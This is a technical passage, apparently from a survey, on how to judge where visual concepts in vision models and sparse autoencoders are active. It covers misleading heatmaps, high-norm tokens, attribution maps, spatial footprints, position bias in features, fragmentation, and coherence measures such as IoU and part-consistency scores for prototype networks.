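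The box around the brightest pixels adds another kind of false precision. At a 95th-percentile cut-off, it encloses the top 5% of pixels, about 2,500, which is the area of roughly two and a half grid cells. Sacha and colleagues describe the same method with a 90th-percentile cut-off, which doubles the number of pixels the box must enclose. Because the cut-off is relative to each map, software will draw a box even if the concept is barely active anywhere in the image. If the map has two separate peaks, the box also encloses everything between them.

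*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) replaces the enlargement with a calculation of the exact receptive field of every position in a network, and builds the pixel heatmap from these regions. This guarantees that no pixel outside a position's region can have influenced its value. The method doesn't show which pixels inside the region mattered, and it is only informative if the regions are small, which excludes vision transformers because each position's region is always the entire image.

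Some pixels in a receptive field influence a value far more than others. The part that drives the value is called its effective receptive field. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) points out that ProtoPNet's enlarged maps tend to cover much more than the relevant pixels, even though the effective receptive field extends well beyond the patch. An enlarged map can therefore include irrelevant pixels near the peak and leave out relevant ones further away.

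### Bright spots on empty background

In vision transformers, the bright position may hold little information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues found that large transformers produce a small share of patch tokens with an unusually large norm (vector length). These tokens tend to appear where neighbouring patches look alike, such as in open sky. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses them to store information about the whole image.

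In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on more models. They took the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model and trained linear classifiers on single tokens, one to predict the token's position in the grid and the other to predict the class of the whole image.

| Model | Position correct, ordinary tokens | Position correct, high-norm tokens | Class correct, ordinary tokens | Class correct, high-norm tokens |
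|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |

In the giant DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3, high-norm tokens predict an image's class much better than ordinary tokens do. They clearly lose position information only in the giant DINOv2, since ordinary tokens in OpenCLIP and DeiT3 barely encode position either. In all four models, high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones at reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. The small DINOv2 is a useful comparison because its maps of token norms show no such artifacts, and its two kinds of token predict the class almost equally well.

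If a latent responds to dogs anywhere in the image, its heatmap may be brightest on the sky above the dog. Someone looking at the gallery might then name the latent "sky" or dismiss it as noise.

The pattern doesn't hold for every architecture. Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested Swin and PVT, transformers that process the image at several resolutions. High-norm tokens in Swin were slightly better than ordinary ones at reconstructing their own pixels, and in PVT they predicted position perfectly. So a large norm isn't a reliable sign of a misplaced activation unless someone has tested that model.

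The usual remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image and give the network somewhere else to keep global information. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean up the attention maps of the giant DINOv2, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.9% to 87.3%. But *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that registers move the effect from background patches to the added tokens rather than eliminate it. A heatmap of the patches therefore omits any response the concept has on the registers. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) adds that high norms are not the root cause of the misleading background patches. Its explanation is that images contain many background patches, and attention lets the network use them as shortcuts for representing the whole scene. A bright background patch may therefore not be about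 the background, even if its norm looks normal.

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how many SAE latents in CLIP have unsteady locations. They cut two crops from each image, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, so a latent that depends only on local content should be active on the same ones. For each latent, they compared the two activation maps over the shared patches with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that activation has to travel to turn one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) is

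CDS = mean of EMD(M₁, M₂) / (√2 × (n − 1)),

where M₁ and M₂ are the maps, each scaled to sum to 1, and n is the number of patches along one side of a crop. The mean is over the latent's five strongest images. For the base CLIP model, n is 14 and the cut-off for a high score is 0.14, which means that activation moves an average of 2.6 patches after a one-patch shift of the frame.

By this standard, 29% of the latents in the base model had unsteady locations, compared with 15% in a larger CLIP model and 32% in a version of that larger model with higher-resolution input. In the base model, the unsteady latents had a combined activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on other tokens. This supports the idea that high-norm tokens cause the shifting bright spots.

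However, a low CDS doesn't prove that a latent uses local evidence. After a one-patch shift, 169 of the 196 patches are still in the frame, so a latent's peak could stay in place even if the latent depends on something far from it. The score measures stability under perturbation, and only for the images that activate the latent most strongly.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) came to a different view of what high-norm tokens contain. They trained separate SAEs on the registers and the high-norm tokens at layer 8 of the small DINOv2. A language model's captions linked the register latents mostly to objects and other high-level content, and the high-norm token latents to background and texture.

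There are two reasons to doubt this account of the high-norm tokens. The first is that the captions describe the image patches at the active positions, and high-norm tokens sit mostly on background, so the captions would mention background whatever the tokens contain. Varma and colleagues did find some independent support, since projecting the activations into CLIP's space gave similar groupings. The second reason is their choice of model. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm artifacts in the final layer of the small DINOv2, but Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% of patch tokens by norm, which selects some tokens whether or not there are artifacts.

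Varma and colleagues also switched off the five most active latents for each kind of token and compared the model's representations before and after. Cosine similarity dropped by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm tokens. Switching off the five least active register latents caused a similar drop of 47.05%, so the first result does not prove that the most active ones carry the important content. Disabling one whole register did almost nothing, while disabling a second caused a drop of about 0.5. The drop seems to come from disrupting the registers as a group, whichever concepts are removed.

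Smoothing can hide these problems. Wittenmayer and colleagues average CLIP's noisy patch features over patches that look semantically similar before training their SAE. The resulting heatmaps are tidier, but each position mixes in information from more of the image, so the bright area is weaker evidence of which pixels produced it.

### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Attribution maps start from the concept's activation and work backwards to the pixels. One family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, treats the activation as an amount to share out. Each unit passes its share, or relevance, down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

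Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j. If a unit with relevance 5.0 received contributions of 3, 1 and 1, its inputs get 3.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Repeating this for every layer distributes the activation over the image.

Researchers originally applied relevance propagation to class scores, but it can start from any single value. For prototypes, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) starts from the highest similarity in the activation map and keeps only the most relevant 2% of pixels. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also uses relevance propagation, because enlarging the activation map relies on the network preserving spatial information.

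Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did the same for SAE latents in CLIP, using a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention. A latent they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the relevance lay on spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another seemed to detect open mouths, but its relevance also covered the eyes and nose, which suggested that it responds to a roaring face.

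An insertion test checked the maps by starting with a blank image, adding patches of the original in order of importance, and recording how quickly the latent's activation recovered. Adding patches in order of relevance restored the activation much faster than adding them in order of activation, in every layer tested. The improvement was modest for latents whose bright spots already matched their meaning.

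Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by eye and counted those whose brightest patches didn't match their relevance. They found few before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22. With a sample of 100, the true share at layer 22 could be from about 9% to 22%. They also acknowledge that the judgement is subjective. Still, the brightest patches of most late-layer latents did match their relevance, so raw activation maps are often a fair guide to it.

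Relevance propagation roughly preserves the total relevance, but different propagation rules divide it differently and so produce different maps. The maps therefore need checking. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a well-known test that replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. The insertion test checks whether the highlighted patches are enough to activate the concept. Its weakness is that a few patches on a blank canvas look nothing like the training images.

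B-cos networks avoid the choice of propagation rule by changing the network itself. A B-cos layer has no bias terms, and each unit computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B − 1),

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and B is a fixed number, usually above 1. For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the layer acts as a matrix multiplied by x. A stack of such layers is a product of matrices, which gives one weight for every pixel value. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT from these layers and made the SAE encoders free of biases too. As a result, a concept's activation, summed over all positions, equals the sum of weight times value over all pixels.

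The contributions of a unit's inputs add up to its output, but removing an input can lower the output by more than that input contributed. For a unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), x = (4, 3) and B = 2, the dot product is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 and the cosine is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96, so the output is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.608. Each input contributes 2.4 × 0.96 = 2.304, exactly half of the output. Setting the second input to zero reduces the dot product to 2.4 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls to 1.44. This drop of 3.168 is larger than the second input's contribution of 2.304 because removing that input also reduces the weight on the first.

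The contributions account for the activation on this image, but they don't predict how it would change if part of the image were different. For the same reason, no additive map can show that a concept needs two things together. If a latent has an activation of 4.0 when eyes and an open mouth are both present and zero otherwise, a map may assign 2.0 to each. A latent that adds 2.0 for eyes and 2.0 for an open mouth would get the same map. Telling the two latents apart requires removing the eyes or the mouth and measuring the activation again.

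B-cos attribution also requires a B-cos network, so it can't provide exact maps for an ordinary ResNet or CLIP model that is already in use. FaCT lost less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet compared with the original B-cos networks. In the user study of FaCT galleries, the maps seemed to make concepts easier to interpret, but that doesn't show whether the maps are accurate.

Editing a concept and seeing how the image changes provides another kind of evidence. Gu and colleagues extended their reconstructions to latents on CLIP-style class tokens, which have no activation map. They used gradients to find the patch latents that were both active and influential for the class-token latent, then strengthened those in the patches and decoded the result into an image. The change in the image suggests what the class-token latent represents, as long as the decoder doesn't introduce other changes.

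### When context is part of the concept

Context can be useful for recognizing a concept. A roaring mouth and a yawning mouth can look alike, for example, and the eyes help to distinguish them. Ro and colleagues therefore treat dependence on context as a property of a latent, which they call its information scope, and not as a defect. Sacha and colleagues call the effect of outside pixels unwanted because it misleads people reading the explanation. These positions are compatible, since a network can benefit from using the eyes even if a heatmap that highlights the mouth leads a reader to conclude wrongly that only the mouth matters.

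How much the context helps depends on the task. Ro and colleagues removed the latents with unsteady locations from CLIP's patch features and trained linear classifiers on the rest. For the base model, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 74.8% to 75.5%. Removing the steady latents cut it to 64.9% and more than halved the score for labelling each region of an image. In the high-resolution model, however, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.9% without the steady latents, so the unsteady ones clearly carried a lot of information about the class. Unsteady latents can therefore be useful to the network even if a reader can learn very little from their bright spots.

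This also affects whether to retrain a network to make its heatmaps more local. The extra training didn't reduce ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds, which suggests its prototypes didn't depend on the surroundings. But ProtoTree's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 72.4% with masking and the strongest setting of the alignment loss. Retraining also produces a different model, so the new model's cleaner heatmaps don't explain the old one.

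For a network already in use, a bright spot shows only that the concept's value is high at that position. To say what the concept responds to, a researcher should compute an attribution map from the same position and show it next to the activation map. If the two maps agree, the concept can reasonably be named after the content under the bright spot. If they disagree, the researcher should name it after the content the attribution map highlights and note that the activation appears elsewhere. If the relevance covers most of the image, naming a scene or a combination of parts will be more accurate than naming one object.

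The distinction also matters for automatic measures of content consistency. If software cropped each image around the activation peak, the crops for a "Despair" latent would show floors, and a score computed from them would measure how consistent the floors are.

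## Spatial footprints: position in the frame and position on the object

A heatmap shows where a concept is active in one image. Combining the concept's heatmaps from thousands of images gives its spatial footprint, which shows whether it is more active in some parts of the frame, such as the top edge or one corner. Beaks can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a concept named "beak" whose footprint covers only the bottom left corner probably has the wrong name.

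### Computing a footprint

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used footprints to sort the 32,000 concepts of an SAE trained on DINOv2. The calculation averages the activation at each position over N images, divides by the total so that the values sum to 1, and takes the entropy:

ω(t) = (1/N) × Σₙ aₙ(t)

p(t) = ω(t) / Σₛ ω(s)

H = −Σₜ p(t) × log₂ p(t),

where aₙ(t) is the activation at position t in image n. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one position, and it rises as the activation spreads out. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of positions that would have the same entropy if they shared the activation equally.

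| Footprint on a 16 by 16 grid | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all 256 patches | 8 | 256 |
| Half in the top two rows, half spread over the rest | 7.4 | 169 |
| Even over the left half | 7 | 128 |
| Even over the top two rows | 5 | 32 |
| One patch | 0 | 1 |

Entropy is a coarse measure, since a concept that is never active on the right half of any image loses only one bit out of eight. It also doesn't depend on how active patches are arranged, so 32 patches scattered across the frame score 5 bits, the same as the top two rows. Entropy works well for ranking thousands of concepts, but someone still has to look at the footprints.

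Rare concepts get low entropy scores by chance. If a latent is active on only 20 patches in the whole dataset, its entropy can't exceed log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, wherever those patches are. To allow for this, a researcher can shift each image's activation map by a random amount, wrapping it around the edges, and compute the entropy again. If many of these shuffles give an entropy as low as the real one, the low score is not evidence that the concept is tied to any position.

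A few strong images can also dominate the average, since one map with a strength of 50 counts as much as ten with a strength of 5. Scaling each active image's map to sum to 1 before averaging removes this effect.

Even a perfect bird-head concept won't reach 8 bits, because photographers tend to put their subjects near the middle. If the dataset has labelled bird heads, the footprint of those heads is a better baseline than a uniform one.

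### Fixed in the frame or fixed on the object

A concept can be active at the same position in the frame across images, such as the top left corner. It can also be active on the same part of an object, such as a bird's head, whether the bird is perched, flying or half out of the picture. The footprint measures only the position in the frame, not whether the concept is active on the same content. Position and content can each be stable or vary, which gives four combinations.

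| | Same content in each image | No shared content |
|---|---|---|
| **Even footprint** | A bird-head concept, active wherever the head is | A concept active on a rug in one image and a car door in the next |
| **Sharp footprint** | A sky concept, active along the top | A corner concept, active on whatever is in the top left corner |

People usually hope to find a concept like the bird-head one. The corner concept repeats perfectly from image to image, but naming it after any object would be a mistake. The concept that has no consistent position either in the frame or on the object may have drifting activation, although its heatmaps could also be misleading.

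The sky concept is harder to judge because sky is nearly always at the top of the frame. The concept might respond to sky, to the top of the frame, or only to sky at the top of the frame. Turning photographs upside down separates these possibilities. If the activation moves to the bottom with the sky, the concept follows the content. If it stays at the top, where the grass is now, the concept follows the position. If it disappears, the concept may need both, or the model may process upside-down scenes poorly. Cropping a photograph so that the sky fills its lower half is a milder version of the same test.

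To measure the place on an object, a researcher needs coordinates that move with the object. Keypoints, which are labelled points such as the tip of the beak and the tip of the tail, can provide them. If b is the beak, e the tail and x the peak of the activation, then

u = (x − b) · (e − b) / ‖e − b‖²

is 0 at the beak and 1 at the tail. Suppose one bird has its beak at pixel column 40 and its tail at column 160, and the activation peaks at column 52 on the same row. Then u is 12 / 120 = 0.1. A larger bird facing the other way has its beak at column 200, its tail at column 20 and its peak at column 182, so u is 18 / 180 = 0.1 again. The two peaks are 130 pixels apart in the frame but at the same place on the bird.

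The coordinate can't be more precise than the grid. With 14-pixel patches, the peak could be up to 7 pixels from the patch's centre, an error of about 0.06 on the smaller bird. With the 32-pixel cells of a ResNet, the error can reach about 0.13, which is too large to tell a beak from an eye. The formula also fails for a bird facing the camera, because the beak and tail nearly coincide in the image.

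Part masks, which outline whole parts, avoid some of these problems. The researcher divides each part's share of the activation by its share of the object's area. If the head covers 10% of the bird and receives 60% of the activation, the ratio is six, meaning the head receives six times as much activation as it would if the activation were spread evenly over the bird. This method requires an outline of every part in every image, which few datasets have.

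A concept can also be active at the same position on different objects. Fel and colleagues ranked the SAE's concepts by how much they contribute to segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image. The top 50 were all active along the borders of objects, including animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. A gallery of such a concept may seem to show unrelated things until someone notices that every bright patch lies on an outline.

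### When a fixed position is expected

A sharp footprint is normal in some datasets. Software that prepares face photographs often rotates and scales them so that the eyes land on the same pixels, and a standard chest X-ray shows the heart in roughly the same place for most patients. An eye or heart concept should have low entropy in these datasets. Sharp footprints are also normal in pictures from a fixed camera.

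But alignment makes the footprint less informative, because position in the frame now matches position on the object. A concept that detects eyes and one that is always active two-fifths of the way down the frame will have matching footprints. Shifting the images by a few patches distinguishes the two concepts. A sharp footprint is still suspicious if it falls outside the subject, such as in an outer corner of an X-ray, beyond the anatomy.

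In varied photographs, a sharp footprint suggests that the concept encodes position or that the dataset has a hidden regularity, such as a watermark. Content like sky is an exception because it has a usual place in the frame.

### Concepts tied to the frame

Fel and colleagues used the base-sized DINOv2 model with four register tokens. Together with 256 patches and one class token, these give 261 positions and a maximum entropy of log₂ 261 = 8.03 bits. They computed footprints over 1.4 million images. The entropies formed a continuum, with most concepts spread almost evenly across positions and a distinct minority concentrated on a few.

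The low-entropy minority included very different kinds of concepts. Some were active only in one region of the frame, such as the left or the bottom. One was active in every image, but only on the class token, and seems to identify that token. Hundreds were active only on registers. Those that Fel and colleagues inspected responded to properties of the whole image, such as motion blur, lighting, lens distortion or artistic style.

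A register-only concept can therefore have consistent content and no location. If it is equally active on all four registers, its entropy is 2 bits, so sorting by entropy would place it next to the corner concepts. It is better to first compute the share of activation on special tokens, and then take the entropy over the patches alone.

Three other concepts stood out because they were weakly active throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Their galleries would be useless, because every photograph has patches in all three positions.

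Similar latents occur in image generators. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in many steps. For each latent, they computed the variance of its activation across images at each position, then averaged this over the grid. The latents with the lowest average variance were active only in particular corners or along certain lines, at both the first and last step. The images that activated them most strongly typically shared neither subject nor simpler features such as colour or texture.

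One would expect this from a map that barely changes. If a latent's mean activation is between 5.00 and 5.02 in every image, the nine highest-ranked images are close to a random draw. Variance alone is a risky filter, though, because a latent that is almost inactive everywhere also has low variance. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would separate the two cases.

Tinaz and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that these latents are by-products of training. Their SAEs must select a fixed number of latents at each position. If there isn't enough meaningful content for that many, a latent that always adds the same thing in the same corner can still reduce the reconstruction error.

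However, a latent with an even activation map can still have a meaning. Some latents in the same SAEs were active more or less uniformly over a picture and seemed to represent its style. One of them responded to cartoons. Adding its direction at every position halfway through generation moved the result closer to the latent's label in 94% of cases, as measured by CLIP, although the average similarity rose only from 0.203 to 0.222.

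### Position in the underlying features

The features an SAE reconstructs can themselves contain position, so not every position-bound concept is an artefact of the SAE. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) measured this in several models. They took the features of about 2.5% of the patches in an image, fitted a linear model to predict each patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and tested it on the remaining patches. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions explain. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect and negative if they are worse than always guessing the average.

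In ordinary photographs the sky is at the top, so a model could predict height in the frame from content alone. To avoid this, Pawlowsky and colleagues used 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same in every direction, 100 textures, and 100 images of random noise.

| Model | Microscope images | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
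| DINOv2, base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Masked autoencoder, base | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CLIP, base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, base | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The models trained on images alone keep far more information about position than those trained with labels or captions. In DINOv2, a few channels are almost pure ramps, with values that rise steadily across the frame whatever the image shows. An SAE needs latents to reconstruct these channels, which probably explains the left, right and bottom concepts.

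Fel and colleagues found that linear decoders could recover a patch's exact position up to layer 8 of DINOv2, after which accuracy collapsed. By the last layers, the positional information had shrunk to two dimensions. This fits the other result, since two ramps are enough to locate a patch roughly but not exactly.

Removing the bias is difficult. Setting the four most positional channels of the small DINOv2 to zero lowered R² on the microscope images only from 0.86 to 0.84. Pawlowsky and colleagues then replaced the model's positional encoding, which gives a transformer each patch's position, with one that only weakens attention between distant patches. After further training to match the original model's features, R² was −0.06. The new model did about as well as the old one on standard segmentation benchmarks, and it segmented battery materials without the errors that the old features had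 caused in the centre or at the bottom of the image. It was weak on large objects, because when the input was enlarged, its features followed local colour and texture and no longer grouped the whole object together.

A high R² shows that position is available in the features, not that a particular concept uses it. But it does affect how to interpret a sharp footprint. A corner latent is unsurprising in DINOv3, but in CLIP it needs another explanation, such as a regularity in the images.

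### Testing whether a CAV depends on position

A CAV's dependence on position can come from its example images. A "stripes" CAV trained on pictures whose stripes are all on the left may represent "stripes on the left". *Explaining Explainability* calls a CAV spatially dependent with respect to two locations if every image with the concept in one location scores higher than every image with the concept in the other.

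If the CAV has a weight for every channel at every position, its own weights give this away. For a layer of height H, width W and depth D, the researcher arranges the weights as an H × W × D block and computes the length of the D weights at each position:

S(h, w) = √( Σ_d v(h, w, d)² ).

With two channels, weights of (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0.06, 0.08) on the right have lengths of 1.0 and 0.1, so the left has ten times the influence per unit of activation. These lengths are called spatial norms. In experiments on synthetic shapes and ImageNet photographs, the norms were roughly uniform when the concept could appear anywhere in the example images. When it appeared in only one region, they were high there and close to zero elsewhere.

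The uniform result is an average over many training runs. Individual CAVs can still favour some positions, and these preferences cancel out in the average. Someone who uses only one CAV should inspect its norms.

Spatially dependent CAVs can show whether the network is sensitive to position. The synthetic dataset included a class called "striped triangles on the left". The researchers measured the share of that class's images in which a small push along a CAV raised the class score. The "stripes left" and "triangle left" CAVs scored high, while the versions for the right often scored no higher than CAVs trained on random images. The network was correct to treat the two sides differently, because position was part of the class definition.

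In skin photographs, a "dark corners" CAV should have high norms in the corners, where the round opening of the instrument leaves the picture black. The norms of a "ruler" CAV should not depend on position, since a ruler can lie anywhere. If they are high only along the bottom edge, most of the example pictures probably had the ruler there.

A CAV with one weight per channel applies the same weights everywhere, so spatial norms can't be computed for it. Its score can still depend on position. In DINOv2, such a CAV could prefer the left side by putting weight on one of the ramp channels. The definition still suggests testing for this by pasting the same striped object on the left and on the right of otherwise identical images and comparing the scores.

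### Concepts active everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues also ranked their concepts by how much each contributes to classifying ImageNet pictures. For a wide range of classes, the top few included what they call an "Elsewhere" concept. An Elsewhere concept for rabbits is active across most of the image but not on the rabbit.

One concept activates only when a rabbit is in the picture, but its spatial footprint doesn't show this. The activation covers a lawn in one picture and a sofa in another, so the heatmaps look like those of a background detector, and the concept seems to have neither a fixed position nor consistent content.

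Fel and colleagues confirmed this dependence with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the concept's activation each time, here over 8,000 masked versions per map. A pixel's importance is the concept's average activation over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. Suppose the concept's strength is 4 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and each region is visible half the time. The rabbit's pixels then score 4, and the lawn's pixels score 2 because the rabbit is also visible in half of the versions that show them. In the real maps, the animal was consistently the most important region, even though the activation lay elsewhere.

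They interpret the concept as a kind of negation, in which the patch is not the object but the object is in the picture. They suggest this would be useful because the classifier uses the average of all patch tokens together with the class token, so evidence for "rabbit" stored in the background survives when something covers part of the rabbit.

The masking experiment is stronger evidence that the concept depends on the rabbit than that it represents negation. The SAE allows only about eight active concepts per token on average. On the rabbit, concepts for ears, fur and eyes compete for those places and could displace a concept that means "there is a rabbit in this picture", leaving it active only in the background. Reading the encoder's values before the SAE discards the weaker ones would help distinguish this explanation from negation.

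Object masks make candidate Elsewhere concepts easy to find. If a rabbit covers 30% of the patches, a concept that activates independently of the rabbit's position should have about 30% of its activation on the rabbit. A rabbit-ear concept has nearly all of its activation there, and an Elsewhere concept has almost none. An ordinary lawn concept would also have almost none, so the researcher has to compare images with and without a rabbit, ideally the same photograph before and after editing the rabbit out.

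### Size and fragmentation

Two concepts with the same footprint can differ greatly in how much of each image they cover. A simple measure of this coverage is the smallest fraction of the grid that holds 80% of the attribution. The researcher sorts the positions from highest to lowest attribution, adds up their values until the sum reaches 80% of the total, and divides the number of positions used by the total number in the grid.

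The same calculation works for an activation map. The 4 by 4 map used earlier to illustrate a concept direction sums to 16.0, so the target is 12.8. Its four highest values, 5.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 2.0, add up to only 12.0, and the fifth, 1.4, brings the sum to 13.4. The extent is therefore 5 of 16 cells, or 31%.

Extent changes with the object's distance from the camera, so it is best to divide it by the object's area. If a concept covers 10% of the bird in most pictures and 80% in a few, those few are worth checking. If the attribution map has negative values, "80% of the total attribution" has no clear meaning. One solution is to use only the positive values.

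Four of the five cells in the example touch, and the fifth lies alone in the bottom left corner. The largest piece holds 11.4 of the 13.4, or 85%. If this share is low for an object that is in one piece, the map is fragmented. A footprint can't show this fragmentation, because averaging over many images fills in the holes.

SAEs are prone to fragmentation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training objective, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the total loss unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole staircase over several latents that each cover scattered bits of it. Yet neighbouring patches are related. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its features better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

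Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into two parts. The encoder estimates a smooth part from the neighbouring patches without looking at the patch itself, and then a local part from whatever the smooth part fails to explain. The loss penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbours:

penalty = Σ w_ij × ‖s_i − s_j‖²,

where s_i and s_j are the smooth codes of neighbouring patches and w_ij is the weight of their connection. For one latent on a row of four patches with all weights equal to 1, strengths of 2, 2, 2, 2 cost nothing, while 2, 0, 2, 0 cost 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. For the local part the loss favours contrast between neighbours, which leaves room for edges and small objects.

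On synthetic data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 96% of comparisons, averaged over four types of SAE. Mencattini and colleagues then trained on DINOv2 features of scenes in which people had outlined every object. For each kind of object, they found the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier trained on the labels. With one common type of SAE, Spatial-SAE raised the average of this ratio from 57.5 to 65.4. A second score measures how well the codes follow the outlines by comparing patches the same distance apart within and across outlines. It rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

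The loss partly rewards smoother maps, so the second score was likely to improve. The F1 result is stronger evidence because it relies on human labels, although large labelled regions such as ceilings and grass suit a method that favours continuous maps. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail. The ordinary SAE's R² was higher by 0.11 for slow changes across the image and by 0.37 for rapid ones, so researchers interested in beaks or outlines may lose detail they need.

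*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) addressed the same problem in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text. For example, an ordinary SAE's park-bench latent was also active on grass. The paper's method first groups patches that attend to each other and lie close together. It then penalises latents that are active in several groups and encourages the patches within a group to share latents. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's active patches and its best-matching group rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance.

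That overlap is weak evidence on its own, because the same procedure produced the groups used for training and for scoring. An SAE could match those groups more closely without matching the objects in the picture. A second test gives more independent support. Language models described what activates each latent in images and in text, and at layer 5 the share of latents with matching descriptions rose by 4.3%. Liao and colleagues didn't score the maps against outlines drawn by people, which would have been a more direct test.

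Several latents may divide one object sensibly into parts, with one covering the head of every bird and another the wing. Object coordinates can distinguish this from fragmentation. If each latent stays on the same part of the bird across images, the latents represent parts. If they swap, so that the head belongs to one latent in one image and to another in the next, neither latent can reliably be named after a part.

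## Coherent concepts: measuring whether the same content is activated

To measure whether a concept is coherent over its whole range of activation, researchers need a way to tell whether it activates on the same kind of content in different images. Published measures use human annotations, a second vision model, or the dictionary that contains the concept. These methods lead to different errors, so a concept can pass one measure and fail another.

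### Overlap with outlined objects

Human annotations came first. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the units of image classifiers with photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. For each unit, they found the activation level that only 0.5% of positions in the dataset exceed, and treated everything above it as the unit's bright region. The match with a label such as "dog" is

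IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where M(x) is the bright region in image x, L(x) is the outlined area, and both sums run over all images. A unit counted as a detector for its best label if this value was above 0.04.

That cut-off is lenient. Suppose a unit's bright regions cover 10,000 pixels in total and the outlined dogs cover 40,000. An overlap of 1,950 pixels gives an IoU of 1,950 / 48,050 = 0.041, so the unit passes as a dog detector even though about four-fifths of its bright region is on other things. A unit that is active only on dog faces might have 9,500 of its 10,000 pixels on dogs, but its IoU is 9,500 / 40,500 = 0.23 because the union includes the rest of each dog. For coherence, the share of the bright region inside the outline is more informative, at 19.5% for the first unit and 95% for the second.

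### Bird parts near the peak

In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) built a measure for prototypes that needs only points, not outlines. They used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs in which people marked the locations of 15 body parts. Each prototype belongs to one species and is tested on that species' test images.

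1. Software enlarges the prototype's activation map to the size of the image and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak.
2. It records which of the 15 parts lie inside the box.
3. For each part, it computes the share of the images in which the box contains that part.
4. The prototype counts as consistent if the highest of these shares is at least 0.8.

A network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that pass. If the beak is in the box in 27 of a species' 30 test images, the share is 0.90 and the prototype passes. If the beak is in the box in only 23, the share is 0.77 and the prototype fails, although sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size.

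The table gives the range over five convolutional backbones.

| Network | Consistency score | Stability score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5% | 19.8–28.9% | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6% | 53.8–60.4% | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5% | 55.3–62.7% | 78.4–82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4% | 53.5–64.7% | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1% | 58.2–67.5% | 81.4–84.8% |
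| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0% | 63.5–72.1% | 82.5–86.5% |

With every backbone, more than two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail. One failing prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo activates on the wing in one picture, the belly in another and the feet in a third. Published galleries had shown little sign of this inconsistency.

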